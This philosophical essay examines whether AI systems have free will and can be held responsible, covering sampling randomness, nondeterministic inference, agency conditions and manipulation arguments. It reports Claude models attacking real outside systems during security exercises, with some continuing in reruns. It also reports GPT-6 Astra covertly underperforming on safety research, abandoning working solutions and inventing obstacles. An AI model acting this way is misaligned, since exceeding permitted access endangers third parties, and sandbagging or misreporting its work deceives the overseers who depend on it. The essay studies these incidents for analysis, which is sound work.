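A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, and they normally stay fixed while people use it. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe how such a model produces text:

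1. The program combines the text so far with the weights, applying the same operations in the same order each time. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. It converts the scores into probabilities.
3. It picks one token, usually by a random draw.
4. It adds that token to the text and starts again.

The first two steps involve no chance. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is

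*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

The temperature *T* is a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. Suppose that a customer-service agent has only three possible next tokens, each of which begins a different action:

| Action | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Pass the case to a person | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
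| Refuse the refund | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The program makes the draw by taking a number between 0 and 1. At *T* = 1, the agent looks up the order if the number is below 0.67, passes the case on if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and refuses if it is higher. The number normally comes from a pseudo-random generator, which follows a fixed rule. Nolte and colleagues used the same kind of rule to produce noise in their simulated cortex. The same seed gives the same sequence of numbers, so if the probabilities are also the same, the model will write the same text. Hydari and Iqbal provide a script that gives two copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, the same seed. With matching software on an ordinary processor, both copies should produce identical text, even though each token is a random draw.

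### Why the highest score can change

An operator can remove the random draw by always taking the token with the highest score, a setting known as temperature zero, but the answers can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 test in which researchers gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

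The differences start with rounding. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the result. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model's token scores come from a huge number of additions, so a different order can change them slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one scores higher.

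Thinking Machines' researchers repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time. This is evidence against the common explanation that answers vary because of the order in which a chip's many processors happen to finish. The researchers traced the variation to the way companies run these models. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the chip divides up its additions differently depending on the size of the batch. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When the researchers made the chip add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change raised the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42.

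Later work has looked for faster methods. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the fixed-order method slowed all eleven, cutting total output per second by 56%. Their alternative generates tokens at full speed, rechecks them in small groups with a fixed order of addition, and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. For more than half of requests, it never had to go back. They also found that answers to the same request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but diverged almost completely after the first difference, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

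Such differences can affect what an agent does. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) tested 188 requests that required a model to call a software function, and two of the calls changed when the make-up of the batch changed. In wider tests, only about 53% of pairs of outputs were identical when the other requests in an ordinary batch changed. Keeping the layout of the calculation fixed for the protected request raised this to 100%.

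The same request can produce different texts even when it isn't batched with others. Qi and colleagues found this when they ran a single request by itself, and the differences stopped only when they switched off one of the chip's standard routines. In one case, a token's score had fallen from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another token ahead. The type of chip also matters. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results when the chip model, software, number format and division of work between chips were the same. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports exact agreement across three generations of chips, but only for one part of the calculation.

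Customers of a commercial service cannot control these conditions. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that answers from OpenAI's service still occasionally diverged across thousands of requests with fixed seeds. The divergence looks random to the customer, much as brain activity looks random to an experimenter who does not know what the person is imagining. The operator can often find and remove the cause.

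Exact repeatability is therefore a poor reason to deny that a machine is an agent. Otherwise, an engineer could remove a machine's agency by fixing the order in which it adds numbers, and restore it by returning to the faster method, which lets the order vary.

### Rewinding a machine's choice

Van Inwagen imagined God returning Alice to the moment before she lied or told the truth. Researchers now routinely do the same with AI systems. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, investigated several incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One unreleased model attacked outside systems, concluded that they were real, and stopped. When the researchers restarted it from earlier points in the record, it continued attacking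 in most of the reruns. Anthropic concluded that the original decision to stop "may have been a lucky outcome".

The researchers could also change the evidence before a rerun. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A single run of each model might not have shown this difference. Fischer and Ravizza could only imagine giving the same person different reasons to see whether she would act differently, but with a language model this is an ordinary experiment.

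Reruns can also test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that it does, and that models don't acknowledge the effect. Researchers generated 45,000 answers from three models, some after inserting a hint into the model's reasoning. But inserted text may not work in the same way as reasoning the model would have produced. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that such edits had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with letting the model write a new continuation from a chosen point. They recommend generating many continuations and comparing those that contain a given reason with those that do not.

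These experiments are not exact replays, because the random numbers differ from run to run. If Anthropic had reused the original random numbers and kept the arithmetic the same, the model would have stopped every time. The mixed outcomes show that the text and weights alone did not determine whether it would stop, but the complete state of the computer may have. Even if it did, on List's view the model may have had alternatives, provided that the best description of it as an agent leaves out the random numbers.

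Potter and Mitchell doubted that a brain could store the odds of every choice. A language model doesn't store such odds, but its weights imply definite ones, even in new situations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations twenty tokens long, and no computer could store a list of their probabilities. But the program can calculate the probability of any one of them by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

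### Agents in a changing world

An AI agent uses a language model repeatedly. At each step, the program turns the model's text into an action, such as a database search, and adds the result to the text for the next step. One different token can therefore change the agent's later actions. For example, an agent handling a refund request may look up the order and grant the refund because the record shows that the parcel never arrived. If a different token leads it to pass the case on instead, that record is never added to the text.

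An agent's database can change between runs even when the seed is fixed. By the time someone repeats the request, the parcel may have arrived, the company may have changed its refund policy, and the time will be different. An agent that works in the world, like a person, does not face exactly the same situation twice. If it grants a refund on Monday and refuses one on Tuesday, the difference is not evidence that it could have refused on Monday.

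But an agent's inputs are much easier to record than a person's. Everything that reaches the model arrives as digits, whereas much of what affects a brain bypasses the senses. Hydari and Iqbal recommend keeping the text given to the model, the results of its actions and the settings, so that investigators can replay a run that went wrong. The recording works only while the agent repeats its original actions. If it searches for something new, the recording has no result to return, and the investigators need a simulated world that can respond.

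### Turing's die and a quantum seed

In his 1950 paper, Turing described a computer that could throw a die, or use an electronic equivalent, and store the result. He noted that people sometimes said such a machine had free will, "though I would not use this phrase myself". An observer could not normally distinguish it from a machine that based its choices on the digits of π, which are determined.

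Turing saw a practical use for randomness. Suppose a machine has to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. It could try every number in order, or it could try numbers at random until it reached 81, without keeping track of its earlier tries. He thought of learning as a similar search, for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. Because such a search probably has many good solutions, a random method seemed to him better than a systematic one. The digits of π would probably work as well as a die for choosing what to try.

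Engineers have since connected language models to a quantum source of randomness. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (2026) describes a system that uses one quantum random number for each token, adding about 0.6% to the typical time per token. The model's weights, scores and probabilities stay the same, so the customer-service agent would still look up the order 67% of the time. But if quantum events are undetermined, the agent could have acted differently from the same starting point.

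For a compatibilist, the new source adds no agency. If the agent responds to reasons, they affect its choice through the scores, which are set before the draw. If the customer sends proof that the parcel was lost, the score for refusing should fall by the same amount whether the next number comes from a seed or a quantum device. A compatibilist might even prefer to remove the draw, because a 9% chance of refusing a refund when looking up the order scores higher gives the agent no extra control. List says we should not expect a free AI system to have indeterministic algorithms. In a paper he discusses, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders call certain machines free because their behaviour is not determined, but List takes this to be about the level at which we describe a system as an agent. A machine with a pseudo-random seed can be indeterministic at that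 level too.

Libertarians cannot treat the two sources as equivalent. With a seed, the past settles every token, so on their view the agent never has a real choice. A quantum source could remove that obstacle, but the luck objection remains, because nothing about the agent explains why the number was 0.95 and not 0.30. The timing of the measurement also matters. The system in *Seed Hijacking* reads its quantum numbers from a stored list. If the device recorded the list before the customer wrote, the outcome of each draw was settled before the agent had any reasons to consider. That is too early for someone like Steward, who thinks that to act is to settle what was previously open. An engineer could make each measurement at the moment of the draw, and a customer would notice no difference, but the number would still come from the measuring device and be independent of the agent's goals.

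## Which conditions for agency AI systems meet

We can ask whether a machine has goals and acts on them regardless of where its random numbers come from. To do this, List uses the same three conditions for free will that he applies to people and animals: intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control.

### When goals explain more than mechanics

Daniel Dennett held that a system is an agent, by definition, if we can usefully predict a wide range of its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. This seems to make agency depend on the observer. List treats a successful explanation of this kind only as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, though she could still drive if she lost it.

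Being able to explain a system in terms of goals isn't always evidence of agency, as List's thermostat shows. His other example is a simple chess program. It scores the legal moves and plays the best one, but we can also describe it, without mentioning choice, as following a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next. List therefore attributes free will to a system only if treating it as an agent explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so. People meet this condition, and he thinks an AI system would too if it were so complex that nobody could in practice explain it any other way.

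The chess program is a harder case than the thermostat. To state the rule for a strong program, we may have to mention the score it tries to maximise, and List admits in a footnote that the rule may then still include the goal. Relying on what people can explain in practice is also awkward, since better tools could let engineers explain a language model mechanically without changing the model.

A more useful test is whether knowing a system's goal reveals a pattern that is hard to see in its calculations. Suppose an AI customer-service agent cannot reach the order database, so it asks the courier where the parcel is. When the courier doesn't answer, it asks the customer for the tracking page. The calculations behind these steps may have little in common, but the agent's goal of finding out whether the parcel arrived explains every step.

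### Beliefs behind inconsistent answers

Intentional agency requires beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent what to bring about. Critics doubt that language models have either, because the models' answers can change with the wording of the question. If a model tells one customer that she has 30 days to return a coat and tells another that he has 14, it is hard to say which return period it believes is correct. Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which produce text that fits statistical patterns.

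List borrows a reply from the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Training may reward a model only for predicting text, but an accurate internal map of the world would help it do that. Beliefs could therefore develop as a by-product of training, and whether they have is an empirical question. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found units in language models that tracked the locations of places and the dates of events. These representations stayed much the same when the researchers reworded the prompts. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded cautiously that the models had "basic ingredients of a world model".

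An internal map is not yet a belief if nothing the system does depends on it. But the finding weakens the claim that nothing stable underlies a model's changing answers. Some inconsistency may also come from comparing different agents. List says that free will would belong to the AI system as a whole, not to the computer that runs it. If the system includes its instructions and records, two agents with different instructions can disagree about a refund even though they share weights. This does not explain why a single agent would contradict itself partway through a case without learning anything new.

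Luciano Floridi does not think agency depends on beliefs. He and J. W. Sanders count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside trigger, and can adapt the rules by which it acts. These conditions make it easier for machines to be agents, but the agency they describe is thinner than the kind List describes. In 2023 Floridi described AI as a new form of agency without human-like intelligence. AI systems have since become much better at solving unfamiliar problems, so anyone who still denies that they are intelligent must mean by intelligence something other than problem-solving, such as understanding.

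### Options and control

When a self-driving car fails to stop at a junction, investigators ask why it drove on instead of stopping. In asking this, they assume that stopping was an option. As List argued about voters, explaining an agent's behaviour by its goals requires supposing that it had options, so a good explanation is evidence that those options are real.

So List's second condition adds little to his first, and anyone who rejects his account of alternatives for humans will reject it for AI systems too. The condition is still useful in practice. If the software lets the customer-service agent look up orders but not pay out money, the agent doesn't have the option of granting a refund.

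The third condition concerns what makes the difference to an action. List raises his arm in a committee meeting because he intends to vote yes. Without that intention he would have kept his arm down, and with it he would also have raised his arm in slightly different circumstances. The exact state of his neurons is too specific to play this role, because many other states would have led to the same vote. For the customer-service agent to control a refund in this sense, two things must be true:

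- If it had not represented the parcel as lost, it would not have granted the refund.
- If it had represented the parcel as lost in a similar case, it would have granted the refund then too.

Engineers can get evidence about both claims by rerunning the case with a different delivery record or a differently worded complaint. If the agent pays everyone who writes angrily, whatever the record shows, its representation of the parcel doesn't affect its decision. Frequent random refusals would count against the second claim. A stricter experiment would keep the text the same and change the representation inside the model. List points out that systems that meet this condition are easier to explain, which gives engineers a practical reason to build them.

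### Martela's two agents

List sets out the conditions without claiming that any existing system meets them. In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), the philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela claims that some existing systems do, and he calls what they have "functional free will". He told ZME Science that a system has it if we can only make sense of its behaviour from the outside by assuming that it makes free choices.

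Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes Martela's two cases. One is Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play Minecraft. Voyager proposes its own tasks, writes short programs to carry them out and saves the ones that work. The other is Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. Martela thinks his conclusion applies broadly to current language-model agents.

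Voyager is a good candidate under List's test. Saying that it is digging for iron because it needs a better pickaxe is much more informative than listing the calculations that produced each line of its program. If it changes its plan when it runs out of wood, the goal explains that too. The drone is weaker evidence because it is fictional. It can show what the conditions would require, but not that any real drone meets them.

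List disagrees with Martela mainly about the label. Martela distinguishes functional free will from "physical free will", which could suggest that machines have only a lesser version of free will. List holds that free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical version that machines could lack.

### An early test of moral reasoning

Compatibilists who care about reasons-responsiveness will want to know whether a model's choices change when the reasons do. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, tested this by giving language models moral dilemmas and looking for four signs of functional free will: weighing outcomes, acting consistently with their values, adjusting to new information, and resolving conflicts between their decisions and values. With the models set to temperature zero, Porter added personal relationships and social pressure to the dilemmas and asked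 the models to reconsider their decisions.

The models changed their choices in response to new information and to inconsistencies they identified. Porter concludes that a deterministic system can have some degree of free will. The hypothesis would have failed by Porter's standard if the models had kept the same decisions regardless of the prompts.

That standard is too easy to meet, because a model that agreed with whoever spoke last would also keep changing its decisions. In a better test, researchers would specify beforehand which changes should matter. Learning that a patient will recover without treatment is a reason to give the medicine to someone else, but learning that the patient's name is Anna is not. Fischer and Ravizza require this kind of pattern when they say that Matilda should stop waltzing for $1,001 if she would stop for $1,000. Another problem with Porter's fourth sign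 is that it includes psychological discomfort, and a model can write that it feels uncomfortable without feeling anything.

### Reasons that carry over to new cases

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of training older Claude models to see whether the models would apply what they learned about good behaviour to unfamiliar situations. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why, or on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not behaviour in separate audits.

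A model that had only memorised suitable responses would do well on familiar cases and badly on unfamiliar ones. The model that gave advice had learned something more general. It may have learned to recognise moral reasons, or it may have become more cautious about everything. Researchers could tell these explanations apart using pairs of cases that differ in one morally important fact, so that caution is right in one and harmful in the other.

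OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a model whose behaviour may have depended on reasons its developers did not want it to act on. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as research on making AI more capable, but about 10% in matched tasks presented as safety research. Staff had also seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles without admitting that it was doing worse work.

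The drop coincided with ethical doubts in the model. Some safety research, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, does give grounds for doubt, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many such tasks would arguably have been right. A person who secretly does bad work on a project she thinks is wrong is still acting for a reason, even if she should have objected openly.

But the doubts may not have caused the drop. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful behaviour. The model might have picked up a habit of working badly after certain descriptions. Researchers could test this by still calling the task safety research but removing whatever gave grounds for doubt. If the model was responding to those grounds, it should then work normally. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap, so not all language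 models behave this way.

There is also evidence that what models learn about good behaviour often fails to carry over to new situations. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's reruns of its security incidents had also shown that new evidence changed some models' behaviour more readily than others'.

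Current models seem to respond to reasons in some situations and not in others, so doing well on one kind of task is weak evidence that they will do well on another. People are inconsistent too. Someone who never lies to her friends may cheat on her taxes. We do not conclude that she cannot respond to reasons, but we expect her to see how the two cases are alike when somebody points it out. The models' inconsistency has nothing to do with determinism, since it would remain even if every random number were fixed in advance.

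### Verschure's six capacities

The psychobiologist Paul Verschure (2026) asks more of a free agent than List does. In *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, he argues that free will is a set of six abilities for controlling one's own behaviour. All six are necessary, but an agent can have each to a greater or lesser degree. He thinks they evolved because animals had to deal with others whose intentions they could not see.

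RUVID's *Un nuevo método permite medir el libre albedrío de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), an article from a Valencian university network, explains the capacities with his example of a person who finds a lost wallet while hurrying to work. Verschure says current AI falls short on every one of them:

| Capacity | The person with the wallet | What Verschure finds missing in current AI |
|---|---|---|
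| Active decoupling | Imagines the owner discovering the loss | The model does not rebuild its representations from its own experience |
| Endogenous drive | Worries about being late for work | Goals come from prompts and from rewards that people design |
| Leeway | Thinks of finding the owner, going to the police or posting a notice | Options come from human training data, and chance picks among them |
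| Normative self-governance | Works out what others expect and resists the urge to keep the money | The model follows norms from training but cannot revise them |
| Diachronic integrity | Stays true to a lifelong habit of honesty | A longer memory does not amount to a lasting commitment |
| Experiential ownership | Recognises the decision as her own | The system does not check intentions, actions and results against a model of itself |

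Verschure says that an agent should generate its options by a deterministic process that depends on its own history, rather than by chance. On his view, being deterministic would not stop a machine from having all six capacities. Mitchell gives noise a larger role in human choice.

Some of his objections to current AI would also apply to people, who learn most of their norms and many of their options from others. He accepts that game-playing programs can invent new strategies by playing against themselves, and that they nearly have some of the capacities. But he denies that they have leeway, because everything they compute serves a reward someone else chose. Much of his case against machines therefore depends on where their goals come from.

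### A test that looks inside

A companion paper, Verschure (2026), in *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, proposes a measure for each capacity. For diachronic integrity, he treats deliberation as a series of steps that shift weight between competing options. If option *i* has weight *p*ᵢ and there are *N* options, the spread of the weights is

*B* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *N*

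*B* is 1 when all the options have equal weight and 0 when one option has all of it. Let *B*₀ be the spread at the start and *B*_J the spread after *J* steps, out of a maximum of *J*ₘₐₓ. If *K* measures how coherent the process remains, the score for integrity is

(*J*/*J*ₘₐₓ) × [(*B*₀ − *B*_J)/*B*₀] × *K*

Suppose the person with the wallet starts with four equally attractive options, so *B*₀ is 1. After six of a possible ten steps, one option has 85% of the weight and the others have 5% each, which makes *B*_J about 0.42. If *K* is 0.9, the score is 0.6 × 0.58 × 0.9, or about 0.31.

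Under the integrity formula, people score higher when they narrow down their options, and Verschure sets the score at zero if they had only one option to begin with. That is a strange result for a measure of integrity, because Martin Luther would score zero for refusing to recant if he never seriously considered recanting.

Verschure wants to replace Turing's imitation game, which tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, with the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy (ESRA). It tests the mechanisms behind behaviour, since a machine could imitate an autonomous person without having any of the six capacities. The procedure is roughly as follows:

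1. The tester assumes that the system has neither autonomy nor responsibility.
2. For each capacity, the theory predicts how an intervention should change something inside the system before its behaviour changes.
3. The tester makes the intervention and checks for that internal change.
4. If the system performs well without the predicted change, the tester treats its performance as mimicry and keeps the original assumption.

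A separate part, ESRA-S, covers the safety limits that a company should place on a system it deploys.

No one appears to have run the full test on an AI system yet. Verschure calls his own review of current AI "diagnostic, not a benchmark run". According to InternetUA's *Хто винен у помилках ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, he also applied his approach to two AI security incidents from 2026. The systems failed at least three of the six criteria, because their goals and rules came from outside and people could change or cancel them. But he examined these incidents afterwards, which is different from intervening in a running system and checking a prediction.

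Looking at mechanisms is a sensible way to catch imitation, but ESRA's measures come from Verschure's theory of the brain. A language model may keep its commitments without any internal process that corresponds to his steps of deliberation. If it failed the test, we would not know whether it lacked the capacity or had it through a different mechanism. He would need to show that his measures also work for systems he did not design them for.

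### Goals that come from someone else

The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we should not regard AI systems as acting on their own. People start, supervise and manage them, so he prefers to speak of collaborations between humans and robots. A self-driving car, for example, needs someone to give it a destination.

List compares a system waiting for a prompt to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant until it wakes. He also imagines a drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats nobody had foreseen. An AI agent that works for hours on one instruction also has to make many choices that the instruction did not mention. Nyholm may be right that people share in what the system does, but an employee who works only on tasks her manager assigns is still an agent.

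Verschure's objection about external rewards is more fundamental, because it applies even to a machine that never stops working. But people didn't choose the hunger and fear they got from evolution, so having goals from an outside source cannot be enough to rule out agency. Anyone defending the objection has to explain why the goals people got from evolution count as their own if the goals a machine gets from a programmer do not.

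One explanation is biological. Mitchell traces an organism's goals to its need to keep itself from falling apart. Keith Farnsworth argued in 2017 that today's robots lack free will mainly because they are not "Kantian wholes", systems whose parts exist by means of the whole and the whole by means of its parts. A cell's membrane holds in the enzymes that help build it, but a robot does not make its own circuits. Enactivists, who explain minds through the activity of living bodies, also tie agency to biology. Stapleton and Froese hold that a genuine agent must have a biological body and experience it with feeling.

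This explains why food is good for a bacterium whatever anyone else wants, whereas winning is good for a chess program only because people built it to win. These goals do have different sources, but that doesn't show that only the bacterium's kind can guide action. Voyager's goal of finding iron affects which tunnel it digs, even though it won't die if it finds none. People also pursue goals that do nothing to keep them alive, and sometimes die for them. An enactivist can reply that only a living creature could come to have such goals, but this claim about how agency begins needs more support than the fact that all the agents we knew before computers were alive.

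Self-maintenance isn't enough for the kind of agency List describes either. A plant repairs itself and grows towards light, but we may be able to explain this without supposing that it compares options. Farnsworth's objection would not apply to a robot that made and repaired its own parts, even if the robot's behaviour were fully determined.

### Agency without consciousness

Some researchers, including the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, connect free will with consciousness, but List separates them. Free will in his sense concerns what a system can do, which we can study from the outside, while consciousness concerns what it is like to be that system. He imagines a being that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing, which could still meet his three conditions for free will. A being that had experiences but could not do anything would fail them.

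Companies are a more familiar comparison. Economists explain what a firm does by its aims and options, and List thinks well-organised groups can meet his conditions. Few people think a firm has feelings of its own. The comparison is imperfect because a firm's decisions depend on the minds of conscious employees. A critic could say that the firm's agency comes from those employees, and that an AI system working alone would have no such source.

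*Moral* agency may not require consciousness either. *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy and moral patiency* (2026) leaves open whether future systems could have a limited form of moral agency without being conscious. It distinguishes being able to act morally from being a creature that others can wrong, and says the latter does require consciousness.

Verschure measures "experiential ownership", the most inward-looking of his capacities, by comparing what an agent intended and expected with what happened. Small errors leave the action fully the agent's own, and larger ones reduce the agent's ownership of it. He sets aside how this feels to the agent, so even this capacity leaves open whether a machine would need to feel anything.

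The harder challenge to List comes from philosophers who think that only conscious things can have beliefs or desires. If they are right, an unconscious machine fails List's first condition, and the units that Gurnee and Tegmark found do not represent cities *to* the model, any more than a paper map represents cities to itself. List uses definitions that do not require consciousness so that he can study agency without first explaining it. This method is reasonable, but it does not refute those philosophers. They have to explain what an unconscious system lacks when it keeps track of where things are, changes its plans as it learns more, and reaches its goal by a route nobody gave it.

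## Can a system made and trained by others be responsible?

An AI agent can pursue goals and find its own ways of reaching them, even though those goals come from the company that trained it. Developers decide what behaviour they want and adjust a model until it mostly behaves that way. The company's control over the model's goals is a bigger obstacle to holding machines responsible than determinism is. An engineer could make a model's choices undetermined by connecting it to a quantum device, but the company would still have chosen what the model tries to achieve. Philosophers have examined the same problem through thought experiments about people whom someone else designs or manipulates.

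### Ernie and Plum

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, compares AI systems with Ernie, a man whom Alfred Mele invented for a thought experiment. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, and she knows its laws and its present state. She works out that if she assembles a zygote from certain atoms and places it in a woman named Mary, it will grow into someone who brings the event about. Thirty years later Ernie, a rational and self-controlled adult, considers his options, decides that a certain act is best and performs it. Suppose that the act is a theft. The case supports an argument with two premises:

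1. Ernie is not responsible for the theft, because of the way Diana made his zygote.
2. As far as responsibility is concerned, there is no important difference between Ernie's zygote and any other zygote in a deterministic universe.

It follows that nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything. Ernie responds to reasons and does what he wholeheartedly wants to do, so he meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set. The argument does not rely on the claim that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, so compatibilists cannot answer it by rejecting that claim, as Frankfurt did.

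Derk Pereboom reaches the same conclusion in smaller steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* sets out. In each of his four cases, Plum kills White. Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions every time, and the cases differ only in what caused his decision:

1. Neuroscientists stimulate his brain electronically and so produce each decision as he makes it.
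2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly, knowing that this would lead him to kill White.
3. The people who raised him indoctrinated him throughout his childhood and youth, with the same result.
4. He grew up normally in a deterministic world, and earlier events led to the same decision.

Pereboom expects us to excuse Plum in the first case and then challenges us to find a difference that would make him responsible in a later one. The delay in the second case does not seem to be such a difference, since programming someone forty years before a murder hardly seems to leave him more responsible than programming him a few seconds before it. If no step makes a difference, we have to excuse Plum in the fourth case too. But a compatibilist can go through the series in reverse, starting with a normal murderer who seems plainly responsible. The series therefore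 shows that all four cases should get the same verdict, without showing which verdict is right.

Kristin Mickelson argues that Mele's conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true. Ernie may lack free will because he did not create himself, and people in an indeterministic universe do not create themselves either. If this is the explanation, the case supports Galen Strawson's regress argument, and determinism is irrelevant. This explanation matters more for machines than the original argument does, because models did not create themselves either, though no developer can predict their actions thirty years ahead as Diana can predict Ernie's.

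### Accepting the design or requiring a history

Compatibilists who say that manipulated people can be responsible give what Michael McKenna calls a hard-line reply. Frankfurt held that if a manipulator gives someone a new character, that person is responsible for the conduct it leads to. Circumstances we do not control shape all of us, and he thought it did not matter whether they are natural forces or other people's plans. On this view, a person's responsibility does not depend on how she came to have her character.

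A soft-line reply says that the manipulated person's history keeps her from being responsible. On this view, responsibility depends partly on the past, just as a red patch of skin is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. Mele supports the historical view with the example of Ann and Beth. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and values many things above philosophy. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of it on reflection. Mele says that Ann is autonomous, meaning that she governs her own values and conduct, but that Beth is not.

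One can excuse Beth without excusing Ernie, because the brainwashers overrode values that Beth had worked out for herself, whereas Ernie had no earlier values for Diana to override. Mele thinks compatibilists should accept that Ernie is free and responsible, and John Martin Fischer does. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer imagines that an ordinary couple conceive Ernie in the usual way, intending him to perform a particular act thirty years later. Their intentions seem irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible.

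Fischer's version makes the first premise of Mele's argument look much weaker. If an identical zygote had formed by chance, it would have grown into a man who weighed the same reasons and committed the same theft. Diana's plan gives us a second person to blame, which may be why we hesitate to blame Ernie. But a killer is no less guilty because somebody hired him. Sceptics about free will can agree that Ernie and the man formed by chance are alike, and conclude that neither deserves blame.

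### Robots with engineered values

Some philosophers find it easier to say that a robot is not free than that Ernie is not. Hallman (2023) uses this to support Mele's conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence, Zygotes, and Free Will*. Hallman assumes that "strong AI" is possible and argues that the way people design a robot keeps it from having the control that free will requires. Since there would be no relevant difference between such a robot and us, we would not have free will either if determinism applied to us in the same way.

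This is the parity argument in reverse, and it is only as strong as our confidence that the robot is unfree. We may be confident because we are picturing today's machines, which may lack feelings or lasting commitments. If we picture a robot that has everything a human mind has, and differs from us only in having a designer, its freedom is as hard to judge as Ernie's.

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), do imagine such a robot. They suppose that engineers have given it consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its own values, and they argue that it still would not be responsible:

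1. An agent is responsible only if it is autonomous.
2. An agent does not hold a value autonomously if its psychology prevents it from giving the value up and it did not arrange this itself.
3. A robot needs at least one goal before it can learn anything, such as a reward function, which scores its results.
4. Engineers supply that goal, and the robot cannot give it up.
5. So the robot is not responsible for actions that stem from that goal.

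The third step is meant to answer the claim that learning frees a machine from its programmers. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that a robot may learn to do things nobody predicted, but they argue that its first goal still guides what it learns. They contrast the robot with a soldier's son who takes on his father's values, becomes a mercenary, and later rejects those values and campaigns for peace.

People did not choose their hunger and fear either, and cannot give them up. Hakli and Mäkelä cannot reply that these came from evolution rather than another person, because they say that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent. The mercenary who changed his life presumably relied on some deeper concern, perhaps sympathy, that he had not chosen either. If one unchosen and permanent value is enough to rule out responsibility, then people are not responsible either.

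The fourth step is also weaker for a language model than for the robots they had in mind. Developers use reward to change a model's weights during training, but they do not score each answer once people are using it. The model may have come to aim at something other than what they rewarded. For example, OpenAI did not want GPT-6 Astra to do covertly worse work on safety research. Researchers would have to test whether a model could reject its values after thinking about them.

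Other philosophers look for a historical condition that excuses Ernie without excusing everyone. Gudmunsen discusses a proposal by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who define an act's causal source as the earlier factor with the strongest and most reliable connection to it. When a woman decides to go home, her decision is normally the source of her going, because in many different circumstances she would have stayed out if she had decided to. The source of Ernie's theft is Diana's intention, because she chose his atoms to ensure that he would commit it.

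The idea applies differently to different actions of the same AI agent. Suppose a company adjusts its customer-service agent until it recommends the company's insurance to every kind of customer. The company's aim then predicts the recommendation better than the agent's reasoning about any one customer does. But if the agent refunds a customer because it found that her parcel was lost, that finding may be the best predictor of the refund, because the company wanted the agent to handle refunds sensibly but had no plan for that parcel.

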